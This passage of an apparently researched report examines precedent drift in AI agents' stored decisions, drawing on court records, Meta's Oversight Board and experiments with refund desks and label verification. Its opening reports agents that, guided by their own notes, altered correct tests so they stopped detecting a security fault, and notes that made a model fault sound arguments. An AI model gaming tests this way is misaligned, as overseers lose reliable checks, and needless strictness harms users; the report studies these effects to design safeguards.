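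Another experiment approximates the case where a correct precedent misleads. Agents spent ten sessions updating software tests that were out of date. They later met tests that were correct and had caught a fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the fault. The table shows how often two models altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

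| What the model could see | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3% | 11% |
| Full record of the earlier sessions | 1% | 45% |
| Its own notes on those sessions | 82% | More than 75% |

A full record preserves the circumstances that made the earlier repair right, while a note may keep only the instruction to update a failing test. Given the full record, Claude Sonnet 5 did not overgeneralise, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did. Keeping the facts of each case therefore helps but does not guarantee that a model will avoid overgeneralising. Liang and colleagues could not reliably identify the dangerous notes by reading them, because how broadly a note was worded did not consistently predict how the agent behaved.

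Notes could also make a model too strict. When users had described being hurt by feedback that was too gentle, Claude Opus 4.7's notes led it to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without them. This resembles Schauer's worry about rules that courts make in response to one memorable case. Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to reveal harmful effects and mostly tested models from one company, so their percentages do not measure how often this happens in everyday use.

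### Projections from simulated agents

The most dramatic figures for long-term drift come from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which projects that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when groups of cooperating agents drift. Arike and colleagues put real models in a simulated market, but Rath also simulated the agents' behaviour, basing all 847 workflows on assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models.

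The paper reports very small p-values for these differences, but in a simulation these show only that the modelled groups differ under its assumptions, not that real agents would behave the same way. Rath nevertheless says the fall in success validates drift as a critical reliability concern. The figures for three proposed remedies, which together supposedly reduce drift by 81.5%, have the same limitation.

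Some of the results also follow partly from how Rath measures drift. Rath scores workflows on an index with 12 components, including how often humans have to intervene and how often the agents agree. Rath reports that the drifting workflows, which have low scores, need more human intervention and have more conflicts than those with high scores, but they scored low partly because of these same problems.

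The proposal to monitor agents over time is still reasonable. Rath would take the first 20 interactions as a baseline and look for later departures from it. This could give a useful warning, but like any baseline taken from early decisions, it would count correcting an early mistake as drift and repeating the mistake as stability.

### How a curated repository differs

None of these experiments had the kind of curator that Feng and colleagues or Caputo propose. In Tian and colleagues' queues, nobody decided which earlier actions should count as precedents. Those actions influenced the agent because it could still see them. Xiong and colleagues' strict filter comes closer, but it checked only whether an output was correct, and the cleared refund would have passed that test.

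The agents also did not record the reasons for their decisions. The cleared refund's record showed the manager's approval but did not mark it as the reason for paying. A curator could add a line such as "paid because a manager approved it; does not apply without approval". That might help a later model notice the difference, although nobody has tested it in these queues. The notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments often left out such limits, which suggests that models should not write these lines unsupervised.

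A company could also use a larger and much more capable model to decide its customers' refunds than any that Tian and colleagues tested, the largest of which has about 36 billion parameters. But among the models they tested, size was a poor predictor of how strongly a model was affected. Qwen3.8-27B was barely affected, while Nemotron-3.5, which has slightly more parameters in total, was affected most.

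A repository usually presents its cases as other people's decisions. When Tian and colleagues rewrote the agent's handling of the cleared item as somebody else's record, most of the effect disappeared in six of seven models. The improvement did not carry over to approving timesheets, a new kind of task, and in some models part of it came from the mere presence of a third party's record. If the result holds up elsewhere, developers could reduce this kind of copying by hiding an agent's own recent decisions from it and showing it reviewed cases decided by others. The labels on those cases would still affect its decisions, as they did at the refund desk.

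## Observed precedent systems: courts and Meta's Oversight Board

Courts have relied on earlier judges' decisions for centuries. Their records show how a collection of precedents changes over decades, while the experiments with AI agents were too short to show this. Meta's Oversight Board, a much younger system, rules on posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is closer to what an AI developer might build, because it interprets rules that a company wrote and can rewrite.

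### Correct when decided, wrong when retrieved

In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court rejected a woman's claim to an old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund after her insured sister died. The sister had left no spouse, children, living parents or named beneficiary, but the statute listed the heirs who could receive the money, and siblings were not among them. A 2015 amendment added siblings. The decision was correct in 2014, but following it in the same situation today would wrongly deny the claim.

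*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tests how well language models answer questions of Thai law, and also measures how often the law cited in court decisions later changes. For 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts, it compares the text of each cited statute section on the day of the decision with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 79,394 decisions (50.7%), at least one cited section had changed or lapsed.

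| Court | Decisions since | Number | Worst change is an amendment | Worst change is a repeal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 1935 | 51,566 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 1998 | 2,025 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 2001 | 101,315 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 2016 | 1,744 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

Age explains part of the difference, since the court with the oldest decisions has the highest figure and the newest court has the lowest. The Constitutional Court's figure is high because Thailand replaced its constitution in 2007 and 2017. Even among the Supreme Court's decisions from the 2010s, half cited a section that was rewritten within five years.

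Akarajaradwong and colleagues call this drift, but it isn't precedent drift, because the law changed and the decisions did not.

A decision counts toward the 50.7% if even one of the sections it cites has changed, so the figure does not mean that half the decisions would come out differently today. Of the 1,670 test items that the researchers built from three of the courts, 71% cite changed law, but about 65% of the individual citations are to unchanged text.

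Many amendments also leave the answer unchanged. The Thai rule on dividing property after a divorce used to mention the man and the woman and now gives each spouse an equal share, which makes no difference to a couple arguing over two plots of land. But an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act removed a protection for some buyers by changing one cross-reference. Of the 759 test items whose cited law had been amended but not repealed, the amendment changed the relevant rule in 428 and only the wording in 331. These proportions may not hold for all 156,650 decisions, because the researchers chose difficult cases for the test.

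The count could also be too low because it compares only statutes, so it misses decisions that became outdated when a later court interpreted the same wording differently.

The length of an amendment was a poor guide to its importance. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 13 language models answer the test questions with the old text and with the current text. On items where the rule had changed, the current text lowered the models' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Changes in wording alone didn't lower scores, however extensive they were, while even the shorter rule changes lowered them by 0.21 points. A maintainer who revises a refund policy therefore can't find all the affected precedents by checking only the paragraphs she rewrote most heavily.

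### How quickly judges stop citing a case

A precedent can lose influence without anybody announcing it, whereas an amendment takes effect on a known date. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, measured this loss by how often courts cite a case as it ages. Between a precedent's first year and its twentieth, citations fall by about 81% in the Supreme Court and about 85% in the federal courts of appeals, one level below.

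Much of the decline comes early. The study covers all 6,299 decisions from the Court's 1946 to 2004 terms, according to Lee Epstein's 2014 review for the legal website Jotwell. The predicted probability that the Court will cite a case falls by 25% within five years but by only 4% between the fifteenth and twentieth years. This probability is a different measure from the number of citations.

Black and Spriggs tested several factors that might make some cases fade faster than others, and few made much difference. Cases faded at almost the same rate whether or not the current justices were ideologically close to those who had decided them. Cases that the Court had interpreted often faded more slowly, but this advantage tended to disappear after about a decade.

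A fall in citations doesn't prove that a rule no longer applies. Judges may cite a newer case that restates it, or the rule may be so well settled that nobody goes to court over it. Citations show how much judges use a precedent, but a forgotten one may still be binding if somebody finds it.

Judges' habit of preferring recent cases gives courts some protection from outdated precedents. A retrieval program that ranks cases only by similarity is as likely to return a 20-year-old decision as one from last week, so a repository has that protection only if someone builds it in.

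### How often the Supreme Court overrules itself

Judges formally remove precedents much less often than they stop citing them. According to Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, 236 of the US Supreme Court's 29,202 rulings up to its 2024 term, or less than 1%, overturned an earlier one. In the 2005 to 2024 terms, 21 of 1,471 rulings did so, or 1.4%. The highest share for any 20-year period was 2.1%, in the 1965 to 1984 terms.

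These percentages count the rulings that overturned earlier decisions, rather than the decisions overturned, and one ruling can overturn several. Pew's breakdown of overturned decisions by how long they had lasted adds up to 292 decisions, or about 1% of all those the Court has made.

| Years before the Court overturned the decision | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 167 |
| 25–49 | 78 |
| 50–74 | 19 |
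| 75–99 | 18 |
| 100 or more | 10 |

The precedents that the US Supreme Court has overturned lasted about 29 years on average. This average doesn't show how long precedents last in general, because it excludes the 99% that the Court has never overturned. The Court also chooses which challenges to hear, and now takes fewer than 100 cases a term out of thousands of petitions.

It isn't always clear whether the Supreme Court has overruled a precedent. Pew relies on a Library of Congress list, which includes a case only if the majority said it was overruling precedent, explicitly or in equivalent words. The official list in GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) also includes overrulings that readers have to deduce from related cases, and its compilers acknowledge that opinions may differ. Law360's *Precedent And The Roberts Court In 4 Charts* reports that about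 2.2% of rulings under John Roberts, chief justice since 2005, "altered" precedent.

In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Court set out a test for deciding whether electoral districts unlawfully weaken the votes of racial minorities. It changed that test in 2026. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Court needed only to "update" it, while Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority "transforms it". Counts of explicit overrulings generally leave out such cases, as Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) points out. Similarly, a log of cases deleted from a repository would not show a change in how the remaining cases are to be read.

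A low overruling rate also doesn't show that the law has hardly drifted. Stare decisis matters most when judges follow an earlier decision they think was wrong. Measuring drift would require asking the justices how they would decide each old case without precedent, which a court has no occasion to do.

Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, found that criticism by lower courts and lawyers was among the stronger predictors of when the Roberts Court would depart from a precedent. Weak precedents probably attract both criticism and departures, so this doesn't prove that the criticism causes the departures. But it suggests that maintainers should record objections from the people who have to apply the stored cases.

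### One sequence of cases and judges

Ideology seems to matter more when the Court overturns a precedent than when a precedent fades. James Spriggs, who co-wrote the citation study, told Law360 that about 71% of overrulings under Roberts were by five votes to four, compared with about 31% under his predecessor, William Rehnquist. A precedent overturned by one vote might have survived if the challenge had come a few years earlier, before a particular justice joined the Court.

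That is plausible, but court records can't confirm it. The padlock example could compare both orders of the same two requests because it was hypothetical. A real court hears only one sequence of disputes, with whichever judges are in office at the time. Comparing it with another country's court would not isolate the effect of order, because the two would also differ in their statutes, judges and disputes.

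The records show that precedents become outdated, lose influence and are occasionally overturned, and roughly how quickly this happens. Models of path dependence, and experiments that can repeat the sequence, are needed to test whether the same cases in a different order would have produced different law.

### Sixty-five decisions from half a million appeals

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds it through an independent trust. Its members serve up to three terms of three years each and usually decide cases in panels.

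Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), earlier decisions have "precedential value" and count as "highly persuasive" when the facts, applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar. A panel can still depart from them. All Board members see a panel's decision before the Board publishes it, and a majority can send the case to a new panel, which may help prevent panels from contradicting each other.

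Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's ruling on each post unless doing so could break the law. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* points out that the Board has no formal legal authority, so this duty comes from Meta's own commitment. If Meta finds identical posts in a similar context, it only has to consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to them.

Nearly all disputes appealed to the Oversight Board leave no precedent. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions for the year, or one decision for about every 8,600 appeals. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* counts 53 decisions, which would make it one for about every 10,500.

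A user must exhaust Meta's own appeals process before taking a dispute to the Oversight Board. The Board's staff then select a pool of cases, from which the Board tries to choose those with the most potential to guide later decisions and policies. This differs from the models of litigation, in which cases reach judgment because the parties fail to settle.

The year's events also influence which cases the Board chooses. In 2024, when many countries voted, its interest in elections led it to cases about voter fraud, misinformation and political satire. Bullying and harassment was the most common subject of users' appeals to restore posts, at 22.3%. Submissions were uneven across regions, with 33% of cases coming from the United States and Canada and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa.

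Nearly half of the year's decisions (31 of 65) were summary decisions. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the Board issues these when Meta reverses its original decision on a post after the Board has selected the case. A language model that learned from this archive might treat moderators' first decisions as usually wrong, although the archive covers only a tiny, carefully chosen group of cases.

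### From an altered video to an audio clip

The Board decides so few cases that it rarely applies a precedent to a similar post. Its cases have a wider effect when the Board uses them to recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta can reject these recommendations but must respond publicly within 60 days.

In one of its cases on altered media, about a video of US President Joe Biden, the Board recommended that Meta label such content. Meta started to do so in May 2024 and now labels a range of video, audio and images. Labels let Meta inform users without removing posts. Over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram, according to the Board's annual report.

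The Oversight Board later considered an audio clip in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians appeared to discuss rigging a parliamentary election. The clip was on the platform less than two weeks before the vote. The Board overturned Meta's decision not to label it because the clip was probably manipulated. By then, a position that began with a case about one video had become a written policy covering other media, and Meta had failed to apply it.

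The two cases' shared subject doesn't by itself show that the first determined the second, but the order may still have mattered. If the audio clip had reached the Board before Meta had a policy of labelling such content, the Board might have had to choose between removing the clip and leaving it up without a label. Its recommendation might then have been specific to audio or elections. Nobody can test this, because the Board saw the video first.

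Other decisions narrowed or reversed a Meta rule. In a 2022 case about a video of a sexual assault in India, the Board recommended an exception to the rule against such content. The exception covers posts that raise awareness of abuse, show no nudity and meet other criteria. Meta applies it only "on escalation", when specialist reviewers consider the post. In the three months from December 2024, the company identified more than 15,000 posts that met the new criteria, including some it would previously have removed.

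The reversal concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied it to people on its list of dangerous individuals, and this led to more removals than any other word. The Board issued a policy advisory opinion, which Meta was free to reject, and the company then in effect ended its blanket ban. Among posts with over 50,000 views, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word after the change. That fits the new policy, but there was no control group, so news events may explain part of the increase.

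These examples come from the Board's own account of its successes. It reports that Meta has implemented, made progress on or already does 74% of the Board's 317 recommendations, but published information confirms full implementation of only 60. Most of the others in that 74% are partly complete, still in progress or reported as implemented by Meta without published proof.

### When Meta rewrites a policy

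When Meta adopts one of the Board's recommendations, the change can make the Board's earlier decisions out of date. Before the exception for awareness-raising posts, the Board could have correctly upheld the removal of a post that Meta should now leave up with a warning screen. Following that decision today would be the same kind of mistake as relying on the Thai ruling about the sister.

Meta can also change a policy against the Board's wishes. In 2025 the Board criticised changes that loosened Meta's safeguards against disinformation and hate speech, according to Improve the News' *Meta's Oversight Board Voices Concern Over Content Policy Changes*. Under the charter, similar policies are one of the conditions that make an earlier decision highly persuasive. After a policy change, a panel could therefore give an old decision less weight without overruling it, even if a new post is identical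 to the old one.

Suppose the Board once upheld the removal of an insult under a rule that Meta has since dropped. That decision gives a new panel little reason to remove the same insult today. If the Board had instead restored a post because removing it violated freedom of expression, that reasoning might still apply, since the charter also requires the Board to consider human rights norms. The effect of a policy change on an earlier decision therefore depends on the reasons for that decision as well as its outcome.

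Amending a statute can have a similar effect on a court's decisions. But Meta both writes the policies and makes the decisions that the Board reviews. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* warns that comparisons with domestic courts wrongly assume that the Board works within a stable legal system with established checks and balances. An AI developer that wrote its own constitution and appointed a panel to decide cases under it would be in much the same position as Meta.

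The Board's archive is public, but the charter doesn't require anyone to mark decisions whose policies have changed. Meta now calls its Hate Speech policy "Hateful Conduct", but the new name doesn't show which rules changed. To find the affected decisions, someone would have to compare the policy behind each one with its current text, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues did for the Thai courts, and then read the decisions to see whether the changed words had mattered.

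## Safeguards from law and logic: distinguishing, overruling, rank and expiry

A maintainer who finds an outdated or mistaken decision still has to choose what to do with it. The table shows how six devices, most of them from law, would work as procedures in a repository.

| Device | When it applies | Who may use it | The stored case | Later cases that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing | A new case has a relevant difference | Any decider | Stays, with a narrower reach | Stay as they are |
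| Overruling | The stored case is wrong or outdated | A higher rank, or the same rank if it may reverse itself | Loses its authority | Stand until someone reviews them |
| Setting aside an unauthorised decision | The decider ignored a binding precedent | The same rank or a higher one | No longer binds that rank | Need review |
| Waiting for a line of decisions | A question is new | Every decider | Binds nobody until enough others agree | Help to form the line |
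| Expiry | A set date arrives or the policy changes | Authorised deciders, who may renew the case | Lapses unless renewed | Keep their own dates |
| Restatement | A set interval ends | Whoever has authority over the policy | Becomes evidence for a written rule | Come under the same rule |

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a field of research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Some of the devices in the table are further along in being applied to AI than others. Canavotto and Horty's proposal for machine norms already allows distinguishing, because it uses the reason model. Caputo mentions waiting for a line of decisions as something alignment researchers might explore. Logicians have modelled overruling and rank to check software that predicts court rulings. Using these models for a chatbot's repository is an extrapolation, as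 is giving its cases expiry dates or restating them as rules.

### How exceptions can empty a precedent

Distinguishing keeps a precedent from being applied to cases it doesn't suit, such as the padlock request in which the user also asked how to avoid leaving marks. But reviewer A's decision to help stays on file and still governs similar requests without that detail, even if the decision was wrong.

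Enough exceptions can make a precedent almost irrelevant. Suppose later reviewers refuse requests for five reasons not weighed in A, and each reason applies to 40% of otherwise similar requests, independently of the others. A's decision would then cover only about 8% of those requests. A log of overrulings would have no entry for this change, because nobody has overruled A.

This may be legitimate development if the people in charge agree with each exception. If reviewers were just looking for ways around A's decision, the repository has drifted even though it passes every consistency check. A maintainer could look for this drift by counting how often reviewers follow each precedent and how often they distinguish it.

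A consideration can also lose its effect when its priority changes. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Accommodating Change*, represent case law as tests that a program applies in order until one succeeds. A refund desk might use these:

1. Deny if the store has banned the customer for cheating.
2. Approve if the game no longer works.
3. Otherwise deny.

If the store swaps the first two tests, the ban no longer affects any outcome. A banned customer with a broken game gets a refund, and any other banned customer would have been denied anyway. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues see a reason to keep such a test, because later changes can make it matter again. For example, the ban will matter if the store adds an approval for customers it charged twice and places it below the ban. They treat removal as a last resort, partly because it can also remove the more detailed factors that fed into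 the test.

### What should trigger an overruling

Trueblood and Hatfield, in *Precedent and Paradigm*, think courts deciding whether to overrule a precedent should look for malfunctions rather than mistakes. A precedent malfunctions when applying it leads to contradictory, unsound or unjust results, even if it seemed sensible at first. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher of science.

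Their main example is *Anns v Merton*, a 1977 decision that gave English courts a two-stage test for whether one person owes another a duty of care. English courts cited it in 189 cases over 13 years, for most of that time with approval. The House of Lords, then the highest court, eventually abandoned the test as too broad. Trueblood and Hatfield consider it misleading to call such a heavily used test mistaken. However, Lord Keith, one of the judges who abandoned it, called *Anns* "a remarkable example of judicial legislation", which strongly suggests that he thought it was a mistake.

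Malfunction is still the more useful trigger for a repository, because a maintainer can look for signs of it. For example, reviewers might cite the same case for opposite answers or keep distinguishing it on weak grounds. But this trigger will miss drift when a precedent shows no such signs and yet gives answers that the authorised deciders would reject.

Courts also limit who may overrule. From 1898 to 1966 the House of Lords had to follow its own past decisions. It then gave itself the power to depart from them and used that power fewer than twenty times in the next forty years.

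### Adding rank and time

The reason model in its basic form has no courts or dates. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, add both, and they develop the idea further in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025). Higher courts bind lower ones, and each court may or may not have to follow itself. A later decision overrules an earlier one if three conditions hold:

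- The earlier case is relevant to the later one.
- The two outcomes are opposite.
- The later court outranks the earlier one, or is the same court and is free to reverse itself.

A court that goes against a binding precedent without this power decides *per incuriam*, meaning in disregard of binding authority. If binding precedents still conflict after these exceptions, the next decider follows the highest court's decision, or its latest decision if it has given several.

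Suppose a repository of padlock cases has three ranks. A board at the top may reverse its own decisions. A panel below it must follow the board's past decisions and its own. A model at the bottom answers users and must follow the decisions of both. Three identical requests have already reached the board or the panel.

| Month | Decider | Decision | Standing when the panel gets a fourth request in June |
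|---|---|---|---|
| January | Panel | Help | The board overruled it in March |
| March | Board | Refuse | Binding |
| May | Panel | Help | *Per incuriam*, because the panel ignored the board |

The panel must therefore refuse in June. A majority vote among the stored cases, as in Chen and Zhang's method, would have led it to help.

The model, at the bottom of the hierarchy, has less freedom than the panel. Di Florio and colleagues assume, as English courts have held, that a lower court must follow a higher one even when the higher court decided *per incuriam*. Suppose the June user can also show a receipt for the lock, and her request goes to the model. The board never weighed a receipt, so its refusal doesn't settle her case. But her case is stronger than the one the panel accepted in May, so the model must follow the panel and help her, even though the panel had no right to make that decision.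 This rule keeps junior deciders from declaring their superiors' rulings invalid, but it also prevents them from correcting an obvious mistake.

The status of one decision can depend on that of several others. If a panel overrules a junior team's decision and someone later finds that the panel had ignored the board, the overruling fails and the junior team's decision regains its authority. A program has to trace the whole chain to determine which cases bind.

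### What rank does to order effects

Ranking reviewers can make a repository's final position independent of the order in which they decide. When padlock reviewers A and B had equal authority, whoever decided first determined whether both users got help. If B outranks A, B's refusal becomes the governing precedent in either order, because A must follow it if B decides first, and B overrules A if A decides first. A's user still gets help only if A decides before B, so some unfairness between users remains.

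When deciders of equal rank are free to reverse one another and the latest decision wins, the advantage shifts from the first decider to the last. The 2024 model suggests a compromise in which a court normally follows its own precedents but may depart from them under special conditions, as when the UK Supreme Court sits in a larger panel than usual. A repository could similarly require five people to reverse a decision made by three.

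Conflicts between simultaneous decisions are harder to resolve. Di Florio and colleagues treat cases from the same day or week as simultaneous if neither court could have read the other's reasons. Two conflicting decisions from the highest court can then leave both outcomes open. Many copies of a model working in parallel would often produce such conflicts, unless their decisions became binding only after a person had reviewed them.

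Overruling a case may also leave in place later decisions that relied on it. Suppose that in February the panel relied on its January decision to help a user who also said she owned the lock. Di Florio and colleagues leave the definition of relevance open, but on one definition the board's March refusal overrules the January decision and not the February one, because the February user had more in her favour. Keeping the February decision is reasonable if ownership justified the answer, but not if the panel simply copied the January decision. A repository should therefore record which precedents each decision relied on, so that somebody can review the decisions that relied on an overruled case.

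None of this helps if a bad decision never reaches the board, or if the board's own judgment has shifted along with the file.

### Living with conflicting cases

Often nobody has the rank to settle a conflict, for example when two crowd workers label similar cases in opposite ways. The basic reason model then fails, because a collection that already contains a conflict stays inconsistent whatever anyone adds to it.

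Canavotto, in *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* (2022), develops Horty's suggestion to require only that a new decision add no new inconsistencies. Her example concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change the country where they pay income tax.

| Person | Against the request | For the request | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Only one month abroad | Permanent job there | Refused, because of the one month |
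| Mrs B | Only one month abroad | Permanent job and bank account there | Granted, because of the job |
| Mr C | Only one month abroad, owns a house at home | Permanent job there | To be decided |

The first two decisions rank the job and the one month in opposite ways, but the decider must still refuse Mr C. His only argument is his job, which was too weak in Mr A's case. Mrs B's case doesn't help him, because she had no house at home. Two conflicting precedents can therefore settle a third case when only one of them applies to it.

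In general, Canavotto's rule forbids a decision only if some precedent defeats it and none supports it. A supporting precedent has the same outcome, rests on the same reason or part of it, and overcame at least the same opposing factors. Canavotto proves that at least one outcome is always permitted. Suppose a precedent defeats even the strongest case for granting a request. Its reason for refusing is then present in the new request and outweighed everything that now favours granting, so the precedent supports refusing.

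One bad entry permits later outcomes like its own, though not every outcome. Suppose Mrs B should have lost, and Mr D's facts are exactly the same as Mr A's. Before Mrs B's case, the decider would have had to refuse Mr D. Now the decider may grant his request, because Mrs B won on the basis of her job after the same single month abroad.

When precedents on both sides leave either outcome open, Canavotto suggests comparing how many precedents support and defeat each outcome. For Mr D the count is tied. But if the decider grants his request, the next person with the same facts has two precedents in her favour and one against. The first decider can therefore break the tie for later cases, and the method counts decisions copied from one another as separate support. A maintainer who uses it should count only decisions that people reached independently.

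The check is at least practical. For Aleven's 147 trade secrets cases and 26 factors, comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would take about 67 million comparisons, while Canavotto's shortcut takes fewer than 300.

### Waiting for a line of decisions

Under the civil law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, something like binding precedent emerges only after a long series of similar decisions. Caputo cites Robert Henry, who argued in 1929 that this doctrine might be better than stare decisis.

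If a repository requires several matching decisions before an answer becomes binding, no single early decision can bind everyone. Suppose one in five decisions is wrong by the authorised deciders' standard, and whichever answer first gets three decisions becomes binding. If the deciders work independently, the wrong answer wins only about 6% of the time. It still wins 20% of the time if they copy the first decision, or if all the decisions come from copies of one model with the same leaning. Reviewers would therefore need to decide without seeing the earlier answers.

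Until a line of decisions forms, similar users may get different answers, as they would if padlock reviewers A and B ignored each other. The method also needs three to five decisions on each question, and rare questions may never get that many.

### Expiry dates

Legislatures sometimes give a statute a sunset clause, which ends the statute on a set date unless they renew it. Courts don't normally set expiry dates for precedents, although judges gradually stop citing old ones. In a repository, an expiry date would send a stored case back to the authorised deciders even if nobody had complained. This would directly remedy drift, provided they judge the case afresh instead of just confirming the old label.

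Deleting expired cases automatically could make drift worse. The refund desk in the first section started with an approval at 2 hours of play and a denial at 10, then added approvals at 5, 7 and 8 hours. The two original cases would expire first, leaving only approvals in the file. A desk that copies the nearest case would then approve everyone, including a customer who had played for 100 hours.

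An expired case should therefore be decided again. If a repository holds 6,000 cases and each lasts three years, somebody must decide 2,000 of them again every year, or about eight per working day. Reviewing cases only when their policy changes would take less work but would miss drift that happens while a policy stays the same.

### Restating cases as rules

Maintainers could also periodically write down the rule that a group of cases supports. For example, from a set of disputes over hunted animals, Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues derive the rule that a hunter has captured an animal if he caught it, or if it was vermin and he was in hot pursuit. They don't propose a schedule for doing this.

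A restatement makes contradictions between scattered cases easier to see. It also lets its writer consider all the cases together, whatever order they arrived in. But if early decisions influenced later ones, the labels already reflect that order, and the restatement will turn the accumulated drift into a rule.

The writer's own views can also enter the restatement. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that some of their priorities probably come from the judgment of the person building the system, because no precedent settles them. If a model wrote the restatement, it might add further errors, since the notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments were nearly always broader than what the user had said. Keeping the original cases alongside the rule would let people check it and preserve the advantage that past cases had over written rules in most of Chen and Zhang's tests.

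### The value of settled decisions

All these ways of correcting a repository make it less predictable. Caputo quotes Sunstein's view that reasoning from precedents brings "a degree of stability and predictability" to law. He also cites the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who thought the core of precedent was that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. By that standard, deciders who changed the repository whenever they changed their minds would hardly be following precedent.

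Suppose a customer buys a game partly because the store has always given refunds when an update removes the co-op mode. If the manager overrules those decisions the next day, the customer loses a protection she had reason to count on. The manager might therefore keep a precedent that she wouldn't adopt today. That precedent would count as drift when compared with the manager's fresh judgment, so anyone measuring drift should also check whether she kept it deliberately.

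This argument is strongest when people can see the decisions or have learned what to expect from repeated treatment, and weaker for a file that nobody outside the company knows about. The store could also protect existing customers by applying its new rule only to games bought after it announces the change. But if a precedent lets a chatbot give dangerous instructions, the maintainer should correct the answer for everyone at once.

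## Safeguards tested on AI systems: checking, pruning and retraining

A maintainer can correct a wrong precedent only after somebody finds it, and a busy repository may hold thousands of cases. Yao and colleagues tested an automatic check for their refund desk. Before the desk's model received a past case, a second model decided the case again from its facts, and the new answer replaced the stored label.

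### Deciding each stored case again

The repository in this test held 468 cases under invented policies. The researchers flipped up to half of the labels, either at random or among the cases that a keyword search ranked highest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then decided 34 doubtful requests, each presented with the three cases that best matched it in that search.

The second model, called the verifier, was either DeepSeek again or Claude Haiku 5.5. In the full version, it judged each retrieved case in a separate call. In a cheaper version, it judged all three in one call, and a case got its own call only if the verifier was unsure about it or if it matched the request especially closely.

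The table shows how many percentage points DeepSeek's decisions moved towards the flipped labels, compared with its decisions when every label was correct.

| What DeepSeek saw with the request | 25% flipped at random | 25% flipped among top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored labels and an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Labels from one of the four verifiers | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
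| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

Verification removed most of the movement. The improvement was statistically clear for three of the four verifiers under random flips and for all four under targeted ones. Taking the majority of four answers from DeepSeek did not help, presumably because all four answers relied on the same wrong labels.

Hiding the labels worked about as well as verification under random flips and needs no extra calls, but it did worse when the flips were targeted. The bottom row suggests why, since DeepSeek's decisions moved even when it had no past cases to mislead it. Correct labels influence it too, and hiding labels removes that useful guidance along with the errors. Because a flipped label is always the opposite of the correct one, losing that guidance can look like a move towards the flipped labels.

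Decisions depended more on which labels were wrong than on how many were. Flipping a tenth of the labels among the top-ranked cases moved decisions by 53.3 points, while flipping half of all labels at random moved them by 30.1. A maintainer with little time should therefore first check the cases the system retrieves most often.

### Why the check missed its target

Yao and colleagues had not planned the analysis behind these figures. Their planned measure was the "shown-label shift", and they wanted verification to cut it by at least 70% when a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. The estimated cuts were 31% to 50%, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

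Both measures count how often DeepSeek's decision moves in the direction of an error, but they define that direction differently. Suppose a request retrieves two cases that deserve denial and one that deserves approval, and the file wrongly records one of the denials as an approval. The planned measure compares the labels DeepSeek sees with the correct ones. If the verifier decides all three cases correctly, the request scores zero whatever DeepSeek does. If the verifier wrongly approves one of the denials, that mistake sets the direction, and the measure counts a move to approval. The unplanned analysis always takes the direction from the flipped labels in the file.

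A verifier does not use the stored labels, so it makes the same mistakes however many of them are wrong. On the planned measure, the verifiers scored between 7.8 and 10.8 points at every level of label flipping, while stored labels scored 15.7 when 25% of them were flipped. This measure shows the harm that verifiers add, whereas the unplanned one mainly shows the harm they remove.

A maintainer needs both figures. When a tenth of the labels were flipped at random, stored labels moved decisions by 8.5 points on the unplanned measure. The verifiers' own mistakes caused a shift of about the same size, though the two aren't strictly comparable. Verifying a file that is already mostly correct may therefore gain little.

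DeepSeek had also confirmed many of the correct labels when Yao and colleagues built the file, which gave it an advantage as a verifier. Haiku did about as well without that advantage, which suggests that the advantage had little effect on DeepSeek's result.

A more basic problem arises when people decided a case because the policy left it open. If the verifier's answer differed, it would replace their ruling with its own, and the repository would lose the human judgement that made it useful. It would be safer to refer these disagreements to a person.

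### Retraining a model on paired decisions

Checking labels does not help when the precedent is correct, as in the queues where agents became more likely to break a rule after rightly making an exception. Tian and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the model itself. Their method, Paired Decision Distillation, trains one model (the student) to reproduce the decisions of another (the teacher):

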